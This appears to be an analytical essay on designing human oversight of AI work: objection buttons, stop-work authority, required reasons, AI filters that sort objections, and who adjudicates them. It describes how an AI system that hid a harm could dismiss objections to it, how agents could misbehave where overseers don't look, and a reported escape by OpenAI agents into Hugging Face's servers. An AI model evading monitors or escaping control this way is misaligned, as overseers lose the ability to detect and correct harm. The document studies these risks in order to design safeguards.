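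Reviewers may also change their behaviour to avoid removal. A watchful reviewer could look ordinary by withholding about 100 of her 120 monthly objections. Peer prediction may not prevent this, because reviewers facing a cutoff care about staying above it rather than about their average score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that no existing scheme guarantees honesty under such non-linear rewards without strong assumptions. It presents one that does for yes-or-no questions, but like other peer prediction schemes, this one compares participants only with each other.

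Some objectors leave voluntarily, as Kauffman did when she stopped marking border crossings. The designer should therefore record who leaves as well as who fails the quality test.

### Alternatives and how shirkers could abuse them

The designer could pay participants for tasks they decline. One worker in McInnis and colleagues' study made the more modest suggestion of letting people who fail an attention check return the task without harming their rating. Paying for declined tasks would remove the immediate loss of pay from refusing harmful work, but it would attract shirkers. If a review takes three minutes and declining takes ten seconds, equal pay makes declining 18 times as lucrative per hour. The designer can prevent this by making people wait the usual three minutes before their next task, though a shirker could still spend that time doing something else.

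A limit on paid refusals would contain the cost, but it must allow for differences between reviewers. The average reviewer objects to about ten jobs a week and a watchful one to about 30. If they refused those jobs instead, a weekly limit of ten would leave the watchful reviewer unpaid for two thirds of her refusals. A better approach would be to start with a low limit and raise it for reviewers if a check of a sample of their refusals shows that they read the task.

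Another option is to score objections separately from ordinary answers. A reviewer who objects to deleting the hospital's access log would then lose no points for not giving the expected "yes". However, a shirker could protect his accuracy score by objecting to every difficult fragment. Checking a random sample of objections would discourage this, as long as the checker asks whether the participant had examined the fragment as well as whether the objection was correct.

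The designer could also protect good-faith objections, so that nobody loses pay, rating or work for making one, even if it is mistaken. A shirker who expects dismissal might then file an objection and claim that any later action against him is retaliation. To limit this, the protection should cover the objection rather than the person. Whoever decides which participants to keep could see a record with the objections removed, and still dismiss the shirker based on his other work. The designer would still have to define good faith, since a saboteur who blocks harmless jobs will also claim to be acting in good faith.

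Protection from the designer may not be enough if a client can cancel the whole contract, as Meta did with Sama. The contract could require the client to pay for a notice period after an objection, giving participants some income while somebody investigates. This would make retaliation more expensive, but a client could still wait a few months and then switch suppliers.

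## Letting participants object, and asking for their reasons

Protecting objectors' pay does little good if they have no clear way to object. If a scheme offers only an answer box, a participant who thinks the work is harmful can give the expected answer, give a false one or leave. Many of the construction workers in *A qualitative investigation of Hispanic construction worker perspectives* similarly felt that leaving the job was their only way to oppose unsafe conditions.

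### Separating the objection from the answer

Suppose five participants review the deletion of the hospital's access log, and two of them answer no in protest even though the code matches its description. To the designer, those two seem to think the description is inaccurate. The majority answer is still yes, the dissenters' accuracy scores fall, and nobody learns why they objected.

With a separate objection button, all five can truthfully answer yes, and two can also object. The designer then knows that the description is accurate and that two people think nobody should run the code. The designer can also still use the answers to estimate error rates, which protest answers would distort.

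### What an objection can do to a job

The designer has to decide what happens to the job once somebody objects. The table compares four powers a participant could have.

| Power | What happens to the job | What an honest objector gains | What a saboteur gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | Someone else gets the subtask | She takes no part in the harm, but it may go ahead | She can keep declining until she draws a job she wants to corrupt |
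| Flag and continue | It goes ahead, and somebody reads the objection later | She leaves a warning, which may come too late | She can bury real warnings under false ones |
| Pause | It waits for a check | She prevents the harm until somebody looks | She can delay any job she reviews |
| Veto | It stops unless she withdraws | She prevents the harm even if the checker is wrong | She can block any job she reviews for good |

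The saboteur can exploit the option to decline tasks only if each declined task is replaced with a new random one. The designer can prevent this by fixing everyone's tasks for the week in advance and not replacing declined tasks.

Flagging works when somebody can still undo the harm. A manager can correct a misleading report a day later, but nobody can retrieve patients' files once the code has sent them to an outside address.

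Pausing prevents such harms, but the designer has to decide how long a pause lasts. A pause that never expires is effectively a veto. If pauses do expire, a saboteur who wants a harmful job to go through can keep the checkers busy with other jobs until its pause runs out. In the running example, honest objections would pause about 970 jobs a week. Suppose the checkers can handle exactly that many. A saboteur who objects to all 500 of her own jobs adds about 450 to the queue, so nearly a third of all pauses expire before anyone checks the job. Jobs that could do irreversible harm should therefore stay paused until somebody has checked them.

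A veto protects against a checker who is mistaken or corrupt. It makes most sense for irreversible actions that can be delayed with little harm, such as permanently deleting a log. It would give each reviewer too much power over an urgent security fix. With any of these powers, an objector should be able to halt the job but not alter its output.

### Stop-work authority in industry

Many industrial workers already have a power to pause, known as stop-work authority. United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022), a guide from an American trade union, includes an agreement that the union reached with Delaware City Refining in 2021. It works as follows:

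1. A worker who believes in good faith that a job is unsafe stops it, and then explains the concern to a supervisor and a union steward.
2. The supervisor assesses the situation with the worker, and brings in other managers and union safety representatives if necessary.
3. If this doesn't settle the matter, the department manager and the local union president assess the situation and report to the refinery manager.
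4. If they find the job unsafe, management tells everyone not to do it until it is safe.

Nobody loses pay, seniority or benefits during the stoppage, even if there turns out to have been no danger. Annual training and wallet cards remind workers of this right.

Other arrangements give workers more or less power. An agreement at Chevron Phillips Chemical Company lets work resume only once the affected staff agree, which comes close to a veto. Under California's rule for oil refineries, any employee, including a contractor's, can recommend a shutdown to the operator in charge of a unit, who can shut it down without asking management. Decomposed oversight could copy the California rule by letting every participant flag a job and giving a whole-job reviewer the power to pause it.

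Workers often don't use their authority to stop unsafe work. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* reports a poll of 2,600 workers in 14 countries by the RAD Group, a consulting firm. Nearly all said their workplace had a stop-work policy, but more than 60% said they wouldn't speak up or intervene if they saw something unsafe. Some feared punishment, and others expected their colleagues to shun them. The United Steelworkers add that workers hold back when management has ignored earlier reports, or when they think the decision belongs to management. The poll measured what people expected to do, so actual behaviour could be better or worse.

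Figures on actual stoppages are harder to interpret. The safety chief of Baker Hughes, an oil and gas company, told Safety+Health that employees stopped work at customers' well sites 50 times in one year because of process-safety risks. It is hard to say whether 50 is a lot without knowing how many dangers workers let pass.

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports on three months of observation at a water utility, including days with six maintenance crews. The crews often stopped jobs, usually by handing them to another crew. They found this easy when they could treat it as a question of how best to finish the job, and they didn't regard it as a safety decision. Safety procedures made them consider stopping but rarely led them to stop. If one crew couldn't comply with a procedure, the next crew would probably have the same problem.

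This suggests giving participants, besides an alarm, an undramatic option such as "pass this to someone who can see more". A participant who doubts whether to delete the access log could send the fragment to someone who can see the client's original request, without accusing anyone. That person must have information or instructions the first participant lacked, because another participant with the same fragment and instructions would probably answer yes.

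Oversight participants may use the power even less than refinery workers, who are often protecting their own lives from a danger they can see. Participants are usually protecting strangers from a harm they see only in part. Havinga and colleagues also note that stop-work policies can create an obligation to stop, which lets an employer blame workers after an accident. The United Steelworkers want agreements to prohibit this. Without a similar rule, a designer could blame participants for not pressing the objection button when a harmful job got through.

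### What a duty to give reasons adds and loses

A designer can also require objectors to explain themselves. A reason can supply outside information that an objection alone lacks. If an objector writes, "This deletes the record of who opened patients' files," somebody can check that claim. Reasons also leave a record, so the designer may notice that people working on different jobs keep raising the same concern.

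Requiring written reasons also makes idle objections more time-consuming. If each reason takes two minutes to write, a shirker who objects to all 500 of his weekly jobs has to write for almost 17 hours. An average reviewer in the running example, with about ten objections, writes for 20 minutes. A watchful reviewer with 30 objections writes for an hour, so the designer should pay for that time.

But a duty to explain also deters people who have noticed a real problem. An experienced reviewer may sense that a fragment is wrong before she can say why, and another may feel moral unease without being able to name a rule that the job breaks. Others lack the time to explain or confidence in the language. Recent immigrants and refugees in Canada said in *Occupational Health and Safety Vulnerability of Recent Immigrants and Refugees* that language difficulties, being new and fear of dismissal had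 stopped them from raising dangers at work. People may also learn which reasons the reader accepts and give those instead of their own.

Suppose that requiring a reason deters a third of truthful objections and two thirds of false ones. In the running example, the number of harmless jobs with an objection falls from 959 to 328 a week, and the number of harmful ones from 11 to 8. The requirement is worthwhile only if missing a harmful job is less than about 215 times as bad as halting a harmless one. These deterrence rates are illustrative, and the real ones could be very different.

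### Trials of required justification in medicine

Doctors provide some of the best evidence, because clinical guidelines resemble a designer's instructions and researchers can count the departures from them. In 2016 Daniella Meeker and colleagues published a randomised trial with 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. As MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* explains, one method was "accountable justification", in which an alert prompted clinicians to justify antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections. According to *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a report on a pilot study, other clinicians could see the reason in the patient's record, which stated that no justification was given if the prescriber left it blank. Prescribers who cancelled the prescription didn't need to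 give a reason.

Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in practices with this alert, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group. The alert therefore seems to have reduced such prescribing by about 7 percentage points. Most of the prescriptions the alert prevented were probably bad deviations, because the trial covered conditions for which guidelines advise against antibiotics.

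The alert may also have prevented some good prescriptions. In the control group, 0.4% of patients returned within 30 days with a possible bacterial infection. The rate was 1.4% when clinicians had the alert and also received monthly emails comparing their prescribing with that of the best performers. No other group had a higher rate than the control group, so the alert alone doesn't explain the increase.

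The benefit faded after the alerts stopped. According to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, inappropriate prescribing in the justification group rose from 6.1% to 10.2% over the following year. In the control group it fell from 14.2% to 11.8%, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

A similar trial had a less clear result. *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid Prescribing* (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of 22,616 patients with acute pain at 48 practices. Clinicians prescribed an opioid to 4.2% of patients in the control group and 3.6% in the group where they had to write a justification. The adjusted odds were 26% lower with justification, but the uncertainty ranged from 54% lower to 18% higher. Opioid prescriptions were much rarer than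 expected, which made any effect hard to detect. The alert was also weaker than Meeker's, because the record didn't state when a clinician had given no reason. The trial didn't establish whether requiring a justification reduced either bad or good deviation.

Barriers stronger than a request for a reason can block good deviations as well as bad ones. Penn Medicine describes a trial of an alert that made it very difficult to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that interacts with it. Clinicians gave up the prescription after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% under standard practice. A review board ended the trial after six months because four patients hadn't received one of the drugs when they needed it, though none came to harm.

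These trials suggest that adding effort to one choice often makes people choose it less. If objecting requires a reason and approving doesn't, participants will probably approve more often. A designer can balance this by also asking for a one-sentence reason for approving any job that could do serious harm. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes a hospital trial that is similarly selective. Clinicians must justify risky opioid prescriptions only for patients at elevated risk of overdose.

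The emails comparing clinicians with each other cut the adjusted odds of an opioid prescription by 40% in Kraemer and colleagues' trial, and in the antibiotic trial their effect was still significant a year after they stopped. Regularly showing reviewers how their objection rates compare with everyone else's could likewise lead the most watchful ones to stop objecting.

### What clinicians write when they override an alert

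Hospitals also ask clinicians for reasons when they override automatic medication warnings. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals, where physicians overrode 95% of all alerts. Physicians selected no reason for 38% of overrides and chose "physician approved override", which doesn't explain the decision, for another 43%. They typed a response for 0.3%, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

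Yet when two clinical pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides, they judged 79% to be appropriate. The sample over-represented the rarer alerts, so the overall share may differ, but the lack of a good reason was still poor evidence of a bad decision. Giving a sensible reason didn't guarantee a good decision either. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts to be inappropriate. Clinicians' most common reason was that they would monitor the patient as recommended, and they typed an explanation in only 18 cases. Neither study had a comparison group that wasn't asked for reasons, so they can't show whether asking deterred anyone from overriding, but they do show that people can satisfy the request without thinking about it.

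A few honest comments can still be very useful. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) studied 120 alert rules at a Boston hospital group that had each drawn at least ten typed comments. They checked samples of the comments against patients' records and found that 62 rules were broken and another 13 ignored important information. One rule meant to warn of low potassium also fired when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number. After staff fixed it, its alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. The comments averaged just 25 characters. One clinician wrote "you are stupid" to an alert that recommended a beta blocker, and the rule turned out not to recognise a beta blocker that patients were already taking.

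The share of alerts with a comment did not help identify the faulty rules. Ranking the rules by how many of their comments contained annoyed words and punctuation worked better, and 16 of the top 20 had a fault, compared with about 12 expected by chance. The wording therefore contained information that a count of objections would miss. In this case, the reasons given for good deviations led to repairs only because somebody read them. The hospital group discovered the comments' value by accident, when a student researcher noticed how frustrated some of them sounded. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues point out in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that some override reasons defer to another person who often can't see them.

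### Letting participants argue with each other

An objector can also give her reasons to the other participants, who may then change their answers. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) tested this on Mechanical Turk. Workers judged whether a sentence implied that somebody had lived in a particular place. Some wrote a justification, and workers who had given the opposite answer read it and could reconsider. On 20 sentences that earlier workers had found especially hard, the full method was right 84% of the time, compared with 58% for a majority vote on the same budget.

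Part of the improvement seems to come from writing the justification. Before seeing any counterargument, workers who had to explain their answers were right 66% of the time, compared with 59% for those who only answered. After reading counterarguments, the first group reached 71%.

Arguments can also mislead. In an early version, almost as many workers abandoned a right answer because of a bad argument as corrected a wrong one because of a good argument. Drapeau and colleagues responded by selecting workers whose justifications scored as complex on a readability formula, which raised accuracy after reconsideration to 78%. In decomposed oversight, this filter would exclude people who write simply, including many who work in a second language. It may also be unreliable, since *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) reports no improvement from using it on a similar task.

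Chen and colleagues instead paired workers who disagreed and let them discuss the question in a live chat. This raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for MicroTalk's single exchange. The chat also lets a lone dissenter change the majority's mind, because anyone she persuades can then persuade others. On a word puzzle with many possible answers, 12 workers improved from 66.7% to 98.8%.

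The drawback is that discussions took 225 seconds on average, while single exchanges took 14. In the running example, about 928 jobs a week receive exactly one objection. If each lone objector discussed the job with the other four reviewers in turn, the discussions would take about 230 hours a week, compared with 14 hours for single exchanges.

Both experiments reduced errors and helped minorities who were right, but every question they used had a right answer. Schaekermann (2018) criticises earlier work, including MicroTalk, for assuming that people can resolve every disagreement. Two reviewers may never agree, for example, on whether an AI system should help with border surveillance. Good arguments in these experiments also tended to cite the task's guidelines, as Chen and colleagues trained workers to do, but somebody who objects to the guidelines themselves has no rule to cite.

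A persuasive saboteur can also exploit discussion. In one of Drapeau and colleagues' experiments, workers changed their answers 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading one written by the researchers. The share of changes that led to the right answer did not differ significantly between the two. If a lone objector shows her argument to four other reviewers, and each independently accepts it at one of these rates, her answer wins a majority of the five 18% of the time with a worker's argument and 63% of the time with a researcher's. A saboteur whose false argument is equally persuasive will succeed just as often. The designer should therefore record everyone's first answer before any discussion, so that sudden changes of opinion are visible.

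### When AI writes the reasons

AI models can now give anyone a well-written argument in seconds. A clinician who would once have typed "CCCC" can submit a fluent paragraph with no more thought. The shirker who objects to all 500 jobs no longer has to spend 17 hours writing, so a required reason does little to discourage him. Complex writing is also not evidence of the writer's care or ability.

AI models can also help honest objectors. A reviewer with little time or limited English can give a model a few rough words and get back a clear statement of her concern. But the model may replace what she noticed with a more conventional worry. If she is reviewing that model's own work, it may also fail to recognize the problem for the same reason it caused it, or deliberately soften her objection. When several participants use one model, their reasons may sound alike, and the designer could mistake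 the similarity for independent confirmation or discard all the reasons as spam.

Since a ban on AI is hard to enforce, designers should ask for claims that are easy to check, whether a person or an AI wrote them. A reader can verify "Line 40 sends the file to this address" in a minute, but can't verify a general essay on privacy. AI can invent such details too, but a quick check will expose them. Participants can also submit their rough notes with the polished version, so the reader can see whether the AI changed their point. Nobody should lose credit for admitting to AI help, because that would encourage people to hide it.

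Asking for checkable details still leaves out honest reviewers who have a hunch but can't point to anything specific. A saboteur can always use an AI model to produce a plausible detail, so a designer who relies heavily on the quality of reasons could end up favouring the saboteur.

### Required, optional and delayed reasons

Requiring a reason before an objection takes effect gives the designer the most information per objection, but also loses the largest number of truthful objections. It suits jobs where a needless halt would be very disruptive and the possible harm is modest.

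A protocol loses fewer objections if it makes giving a reason optional rather than required. Most people may leave the box empty, as in the Saudi hospitals, but a few short comments can be enough to find a fault. The designer still needs another way to investigate objections that come with no stated reason, such as running the code or having somebody read the neighbouring fragments.

With delayed reasons, an objection takes effect immediately and the participant explains it later, as in the refinery agreement, which lets workers stop the job before explaining why. This is useful when the harm could be urgent or irreversible, and it gives people time to work out what bothered them. Nobody appears to have tested it in decomposed oversight. A saboteur could also pause the work before having to justify it, so the designer has to limit how many pauses each person can start without first giving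 a reason.

A form for delayed reasons could look like this:

1. **Your answer to the task as set:** yes / no / I have not answered
2. **What do you object to?** this fragment / the whole job / the instructions
3. **What should happen now?** carry on and have someone look later / pause the job / pass it to someone who can see more
4. **How soon could harm happen?** today / later / I don't know
5. **Can you say why?**
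   - I can point to something: (file, line or record)
   - I can say who might be harmed: (a few words are enough, in any language)
   - I cannot explain yet
6. **What would help you explain?** more time / the neighbouring fragments / the client's original request / a conversation
7. **Did you use AI?** no / for the wording / it raised the concern (please include your own notes)

Participants who choose "I cannot explain yet" could have two working days to add a reason, while somebody with more context takes a first look at the job. If 30% of the roughly 1,000 weekly objections in the running example had no reason, and each first look took ten minutes, these looks would take about 50 hours a week. If the participant never adds a reason, the objection stays on record and the result of the first look stands.

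The designer could let each participant start ten unexplained pauses a week and treat any further unexplained objections as flags. A saboteur who objects to all 500 jobs without giving a reason would then pause only ten of them. A watchful reviewer who objects to 30 jobs could still pause all 30 if she can explain 20 of her objections. If she can explain fewer, the rest would still reach a reader as flags.

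## Deciding who judges objections when AI sorts them first

Somebody has to read each objection and decide whether the job should go ahead. In the running example, if one objection is enough to flag a job, participants flag about 970 jobs a week, of which only 11 are harmful. At an hour per job, reading them all would take 24 people working full time. Requiring two objections would cut the work sharply but miss most of those harmful jobs. A designer who still wants one objection to be enough will therefore be tempted to use a filter, an AI system that sorts the objections and decides which ones a person will see.

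### What the filter decides

Suppose the filter passes 80% of the harmful flagged jobs to a person and 10% of the harmless ones.

| Jobs per week | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by participants | 11 | 959 | 970 |
| Passed to a person | 9 | 96 | 105 |
| Dismissed by the filter | 2 | 863 | 865 |

If the readers recognise every harm they see, the scheme catches about nine of the 20 harmful jobs with 105 hours of reading. Another nine never drew an objection, and the filter dismisses the objections to the other two. Without a filter, people who spent the same 105 hours on the jobs with the most objections would find only about four.

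The filter saves about 390 checks for every harmful job it wrongly dismisses. If a check costs $100, the filter is worthwhile only when a missed harm costs less than about $39,000. Above that, reading everything is cheaper, if the designer can find enough readers.

Whoever controls the filter now holds most of the power, because the filter settles 865 cases a week and people settle 105. When the filter dismisses an objection, the job has about a 1 in 390 chance of being harmful, not much higher than the 1 in 500 chance for a job picked at random. The dismissal therefore nearly cancels the evidence of harm that the participant's objection provided.

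Checking a random tenth of the dismissed flags takes about 87 hours a week and finds a wrongly dismissed job only once every four or five weeks. Like random review of unflagged work, this measures failures more than it prevents them. It also reveals changes slowly. If the filter began passing on only 60% of harmful jobs, the checkers would find a wrongly dismissed one about every two weeks and would need months to be confident that the increase wasn't chance.

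A filter that does well on average can also miss a whole type of harmful job. Suppose one of the 20 harmful jobs each week sends data outside the organisation, and the filter dismisses every objection to such jobs. It could still pass on objections to 80% of harmful jobs overall, and the random checks would find one of these dismissals only about once every 18 weeks. The designer can find such gaps sooner by having people read all the dismissed flags in the most dangerous categories, or by planting harmful jobs.

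### How regulators sort tips

Financial regulators also receive large numbers of tips. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American financial markets, received about 27,000 from whistleblowers in fiscal year 2025, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen. A whistleblower who provides a useful tip can receive 10% to 30% of the penalties in a successful case worth over $1 million, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

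A few people can take up much of the readers' time. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out* reports that two people sent about 14,000 tips in fiscal 2024, while everyone else together sent about 11,000. Those two may have been sincere, but they had the same effect on the queue as a saboteur who objects to everything.

Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* suggests using generative AI to first sort the more than 45,000 tips, complaints and referrals the SEC receives each year. The AI would categorise them by how specific and verifiable their allegations are. Like a duty to give reasons, this would put honest people with only a hunch at a disadvantage. Schneier and Sanders (2024) warn in *The SEC Whistleblower Program Is Dominating Regulatory Enforcement* that AI could multiply the number of tips even as it helps staff process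 them.

*Michael Selig Says CFTC Will Use AI To Filter Crypto Applications* (Basu, 2026) reports that another regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, is building AI tools to filter out weak applications from crypto companies, partly to cope with staff cuts. A company will usually notice a rejection and has a financial reason to contest it, but a participant in an oversight protocol may never learn that an AI filter dismissed their objection without anyone reading it.

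### Filters with a conflict of interest

The AI system that did the work is the worst choice to filter objections to it, although it is the most convenient because it already has the context. If the system hid a harm deliberately, it has the same reason to dismiss an objection about that harm. If it caused the harm through a misunderstanding, it may misunderstand the objection too. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who oversees an AI system's output should benefit from that output being approved, and the same principle rules out the system itself. They also warn that an agent able to predict what overseers won't inspect could limit its misbehaviour to those areas. An agent that runs the filter doesn't have to predict this, because it chooses which objections overseers see.

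A separate copy of the system has no direct stake in the job, but it has the same blind spots. Suppose half of all harmful jobs result from a misunderstanding that the copy shares, and it passes only 20% of the objections to those jobs. People would then see between five and six harmful jobs a week instead of nine. A test that used only harmful jobs without this misunderstanding would still show a pass rate of 80%. A model from another developer is a better choice, although the nine models in Kohli's study, which came from seven companies, made many of the same mistakes.

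A filter trained on past rulings reflects the interests of whoever made them. If the designer tended to dismiss objections that would have delayed a valuable client's work, the filter will learn to dismiss them too. It may still look more neutral than the designer, because no person with a stake in the job appears to be deciding.

### How past dismissals teach a filter to dismiss

Training on past rulings can also make a filter worse over time. The records include both objections that a person read and rejected and objections that an earlier filter dismissed unread. If the designer labels both kinds "harmless", the new filter learns to repeat the old one's mistakes.

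Suppose people uphold 80% of the objections they read about harmful jobs, and each new filter passes harmful jobs at the rate at which objections to them succeeded under the previous filter.

| Filter | Harmful flagged jobs passed to a person | Harmful flagged jobs where the objection succeeds | Harmful jobs stopped per week (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 64% | 7.1 |
| Second | 64% | 51% | 5.7 |
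| Third | 51% | 41% | 4.6 |
| Fourth | 41% | 33% | 3.6 |

After three rounds of retraining, the scheme stops about half as many harmful jobs as it did at first, even though the readers are no worse at their work. Many real filters pass everything above a cutoff score, so their performance could decline less steadily. It might not change for a while, and then a whole category of harm could fall below the cutoff at once.

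In the hospital example, this could happen without anybody acting in bad faith. Suppose people correctly rejected 40 objections to deleting duplicate logs. The filter learns to dismiss objections to deleting any log, including the one about the log of who opened patients' files.

The designer can prevent much of this by training only on objections a person has read, including the random tenth of dismissed flags. Each flag in that sample should count ten times, because it represents ten dismissals. The new filter can then learn from harms the old one missed, but it will still copy the readers' mistakes.

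Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar loop in the training of AI agents. A tired overseer approves a plan because it reads fluently. If developers treat the approval as a sign of success, training rewards confident, easily skimmed summaries, even if developers don't intend it, and the next overseer is even less likely to look closely. The paper reviews earlier research and reports no new experiment, so the loop is plausible but the size of its effect is unknown.

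### The people who read what is left

The readers' judgement can decline as well. Mitchell and colleagues apply Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. A person who reads only the objections a filter selects may similarly lose her sense of what it leaves out.

The paper's proposed remedies include regular practice without AI and having overseers record their own view before they see the AI's. It also suggests monitoring whether people spend less time on each review while their approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start adjusting their work to score well on it.

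A designer can combine some of these remedies by mixing the 105 flags the filter passed with the 87 from the random sample, without telling readers which are which. Readers would then see a wider range of objections and couldn't simply follow the filter.

The ruling also has to be a real choice. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me*, 274 people each dealt with ten critical situations. The screen showed six possible actions, and a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them available. The last situation ended in a crash whatever people did. Those with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but people with two, four and six did not differ significantly. Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

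In the first nine situations, the AI system always left a correct action available, but it significantly improved people's decisions only when it left them a single action, which is when they contributed least. The experiment used a simulation with no real consequences, and most participants probably had little experience with drones.

A screen with only a "confirm dismissal" button would give the person reading objections just one action. She should be able to uphold an objection, dismiss it or ask for more context, and upholding it has to keep the job stopped. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it.

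### Choosing an adjudicator

The adjudicator is whoever decides whether an objection is upheld. Each of the main candidates has a different weakness.

| Adjudicator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The designer | Knows the job's purpose and can correct the instructions | May have written the harmful instruction, and bears the cost of delay |
| A panel of participants | Knows the work and didn't write the instructions | May share the other participants' blind spots and fears |
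| An independent body | Can rule against the designer | Needs access to the job, and money from somebody |
| A second AI system, with appeal to a person | Fast and cheap | Depends on objectors to appeal |

The designer is a sensible choice to judge simple misunderstandings, such as a fragment with the wrong description. But when the objection is to the instructions, the designer would be judging her own work.

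A panel needs more information than the original reviewers had. If its members see only what those reviewers saw, each has a 15% chance of recognising a harm, and a majority of three would uphold only about 6% of objections to harmful jobs. But having all three members read all 105 jobs in full would take 315 hours a week. Choosing panel members at random protects well against saboteurs. If 5% of participants are saboteurs, they would hold a majority on fewer than 1% of three-person panels.

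An independent body could read the same 105 jobs with about three full-time staff. It would know less about the work than the designer, so it would need the right to see the client's original request and to question the people involved. If the designer pays for the body, a long contract would make it harder for the designer to punish unwelcome rulings.

With a second AI system, the objector decides which dismissals a person reviews. Suppose participants appeal half of the wrong dismissals and a fifth of the right ones, because people who have noticed a real harm tend to be more persistent. Human reviewers would then read about 174 appeals a week and find one more harmful job. About one appeal in 156 would reveal a harmful job, compared with one in 390 randomly chosen dismissals. These appeal rates are illustrative, and the advantage could disappear if objectors are tired or frightened.

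A protocol can combine these options. The AI system could sort the objections, the designer could correct obvious misunderstandings, and the independent body could hear appeals and any objection to the designer's instructions.

### How NASA handles aviation's safety reports

American aviation has had an independent body of this kind for 50 years. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop near Washington after the crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning everyone else.

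The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, set up a reporting programme in 1975. According to *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, it recognised that people wouldn't trust a system run by the agency that could punish them, so it asked NASA to run it. NASA has operated the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe how it works:

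1. A pilot, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else sends NASA a report, with their name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. They may phone the reporter for more information.
3. NASA returns the strip as a receipt, keeps no copy of it, and removes anything else that could identify the people involved.
4. If the report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert to an organisation that can deal with it.

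The FAA doesn't seek these reports or use them to punish anyone, unless they concern crimes or accidents. NASA passes those reports on with the names included. Someone who broke a rule can use the receipt to avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. To qualify, the person must have reported it within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years, and the violation must have been "inadvertent and not deliberate".

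Human sorting is feasible on this scale. NASA received about 2,040 reports a week in 2023, twice the number of flags in the running example. Each of its analysts has at least ten years' experience in their field, according to slides from NASA (2021). An older InvestigateWest article said there were about ten reviewers, all part-time. But the reviewers fully processed only 20% of the reports, and reading a short account takes less time than checking an AI system's code.

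NASA researchers have also tried AI on these reports. *Uncovering Resilient Behavior* (2025) proposes using a Llama language model to search more than 250,000 of them for cases where crews recovered well from a problem. This search doesn't decide which reports people read, so a mistake would weaken a study but wouldn't keep people from seeing a warning, as a mistake at intake could.

In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 246 reports. The other reports are still useful, because analysts can search the whole collection for patterns that no single report reveals. A designer could similarly keep dismissed objections and look for concerns that recur across jobs.

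NASA calls the number of accidents the system has prevented unknowable. The system also differs from decomposed oversight in two ways. First, NASA can't halt a flight or correct a hazard, so it depends on others to act. Second, the waiver covers inadvertent violations, whereas conscientious deviation is deliberate. A rule like the FAA's would not protect a participant who falsifies an answer in protest, and one who answers truthfully and objects separately would not need it, as long as the instructions allow objections. The FAA also helps to fund the system, so NASA isn't completely independent.

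### The dismissals at OpenAI

Such rules work only if people can tell which disclosures they cover. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people, who turned out to be the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke the company's rules or did their jobs.

In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI later opened an inquiry into a press leak about its model designs. Its security team asked the three to unlock their phones and found that some of them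 had set messages on the app Signal to disappear.

In its first statement, quoted in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. In its 9 October statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described, that it is very forgiving of good-faith mistakes, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman added that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

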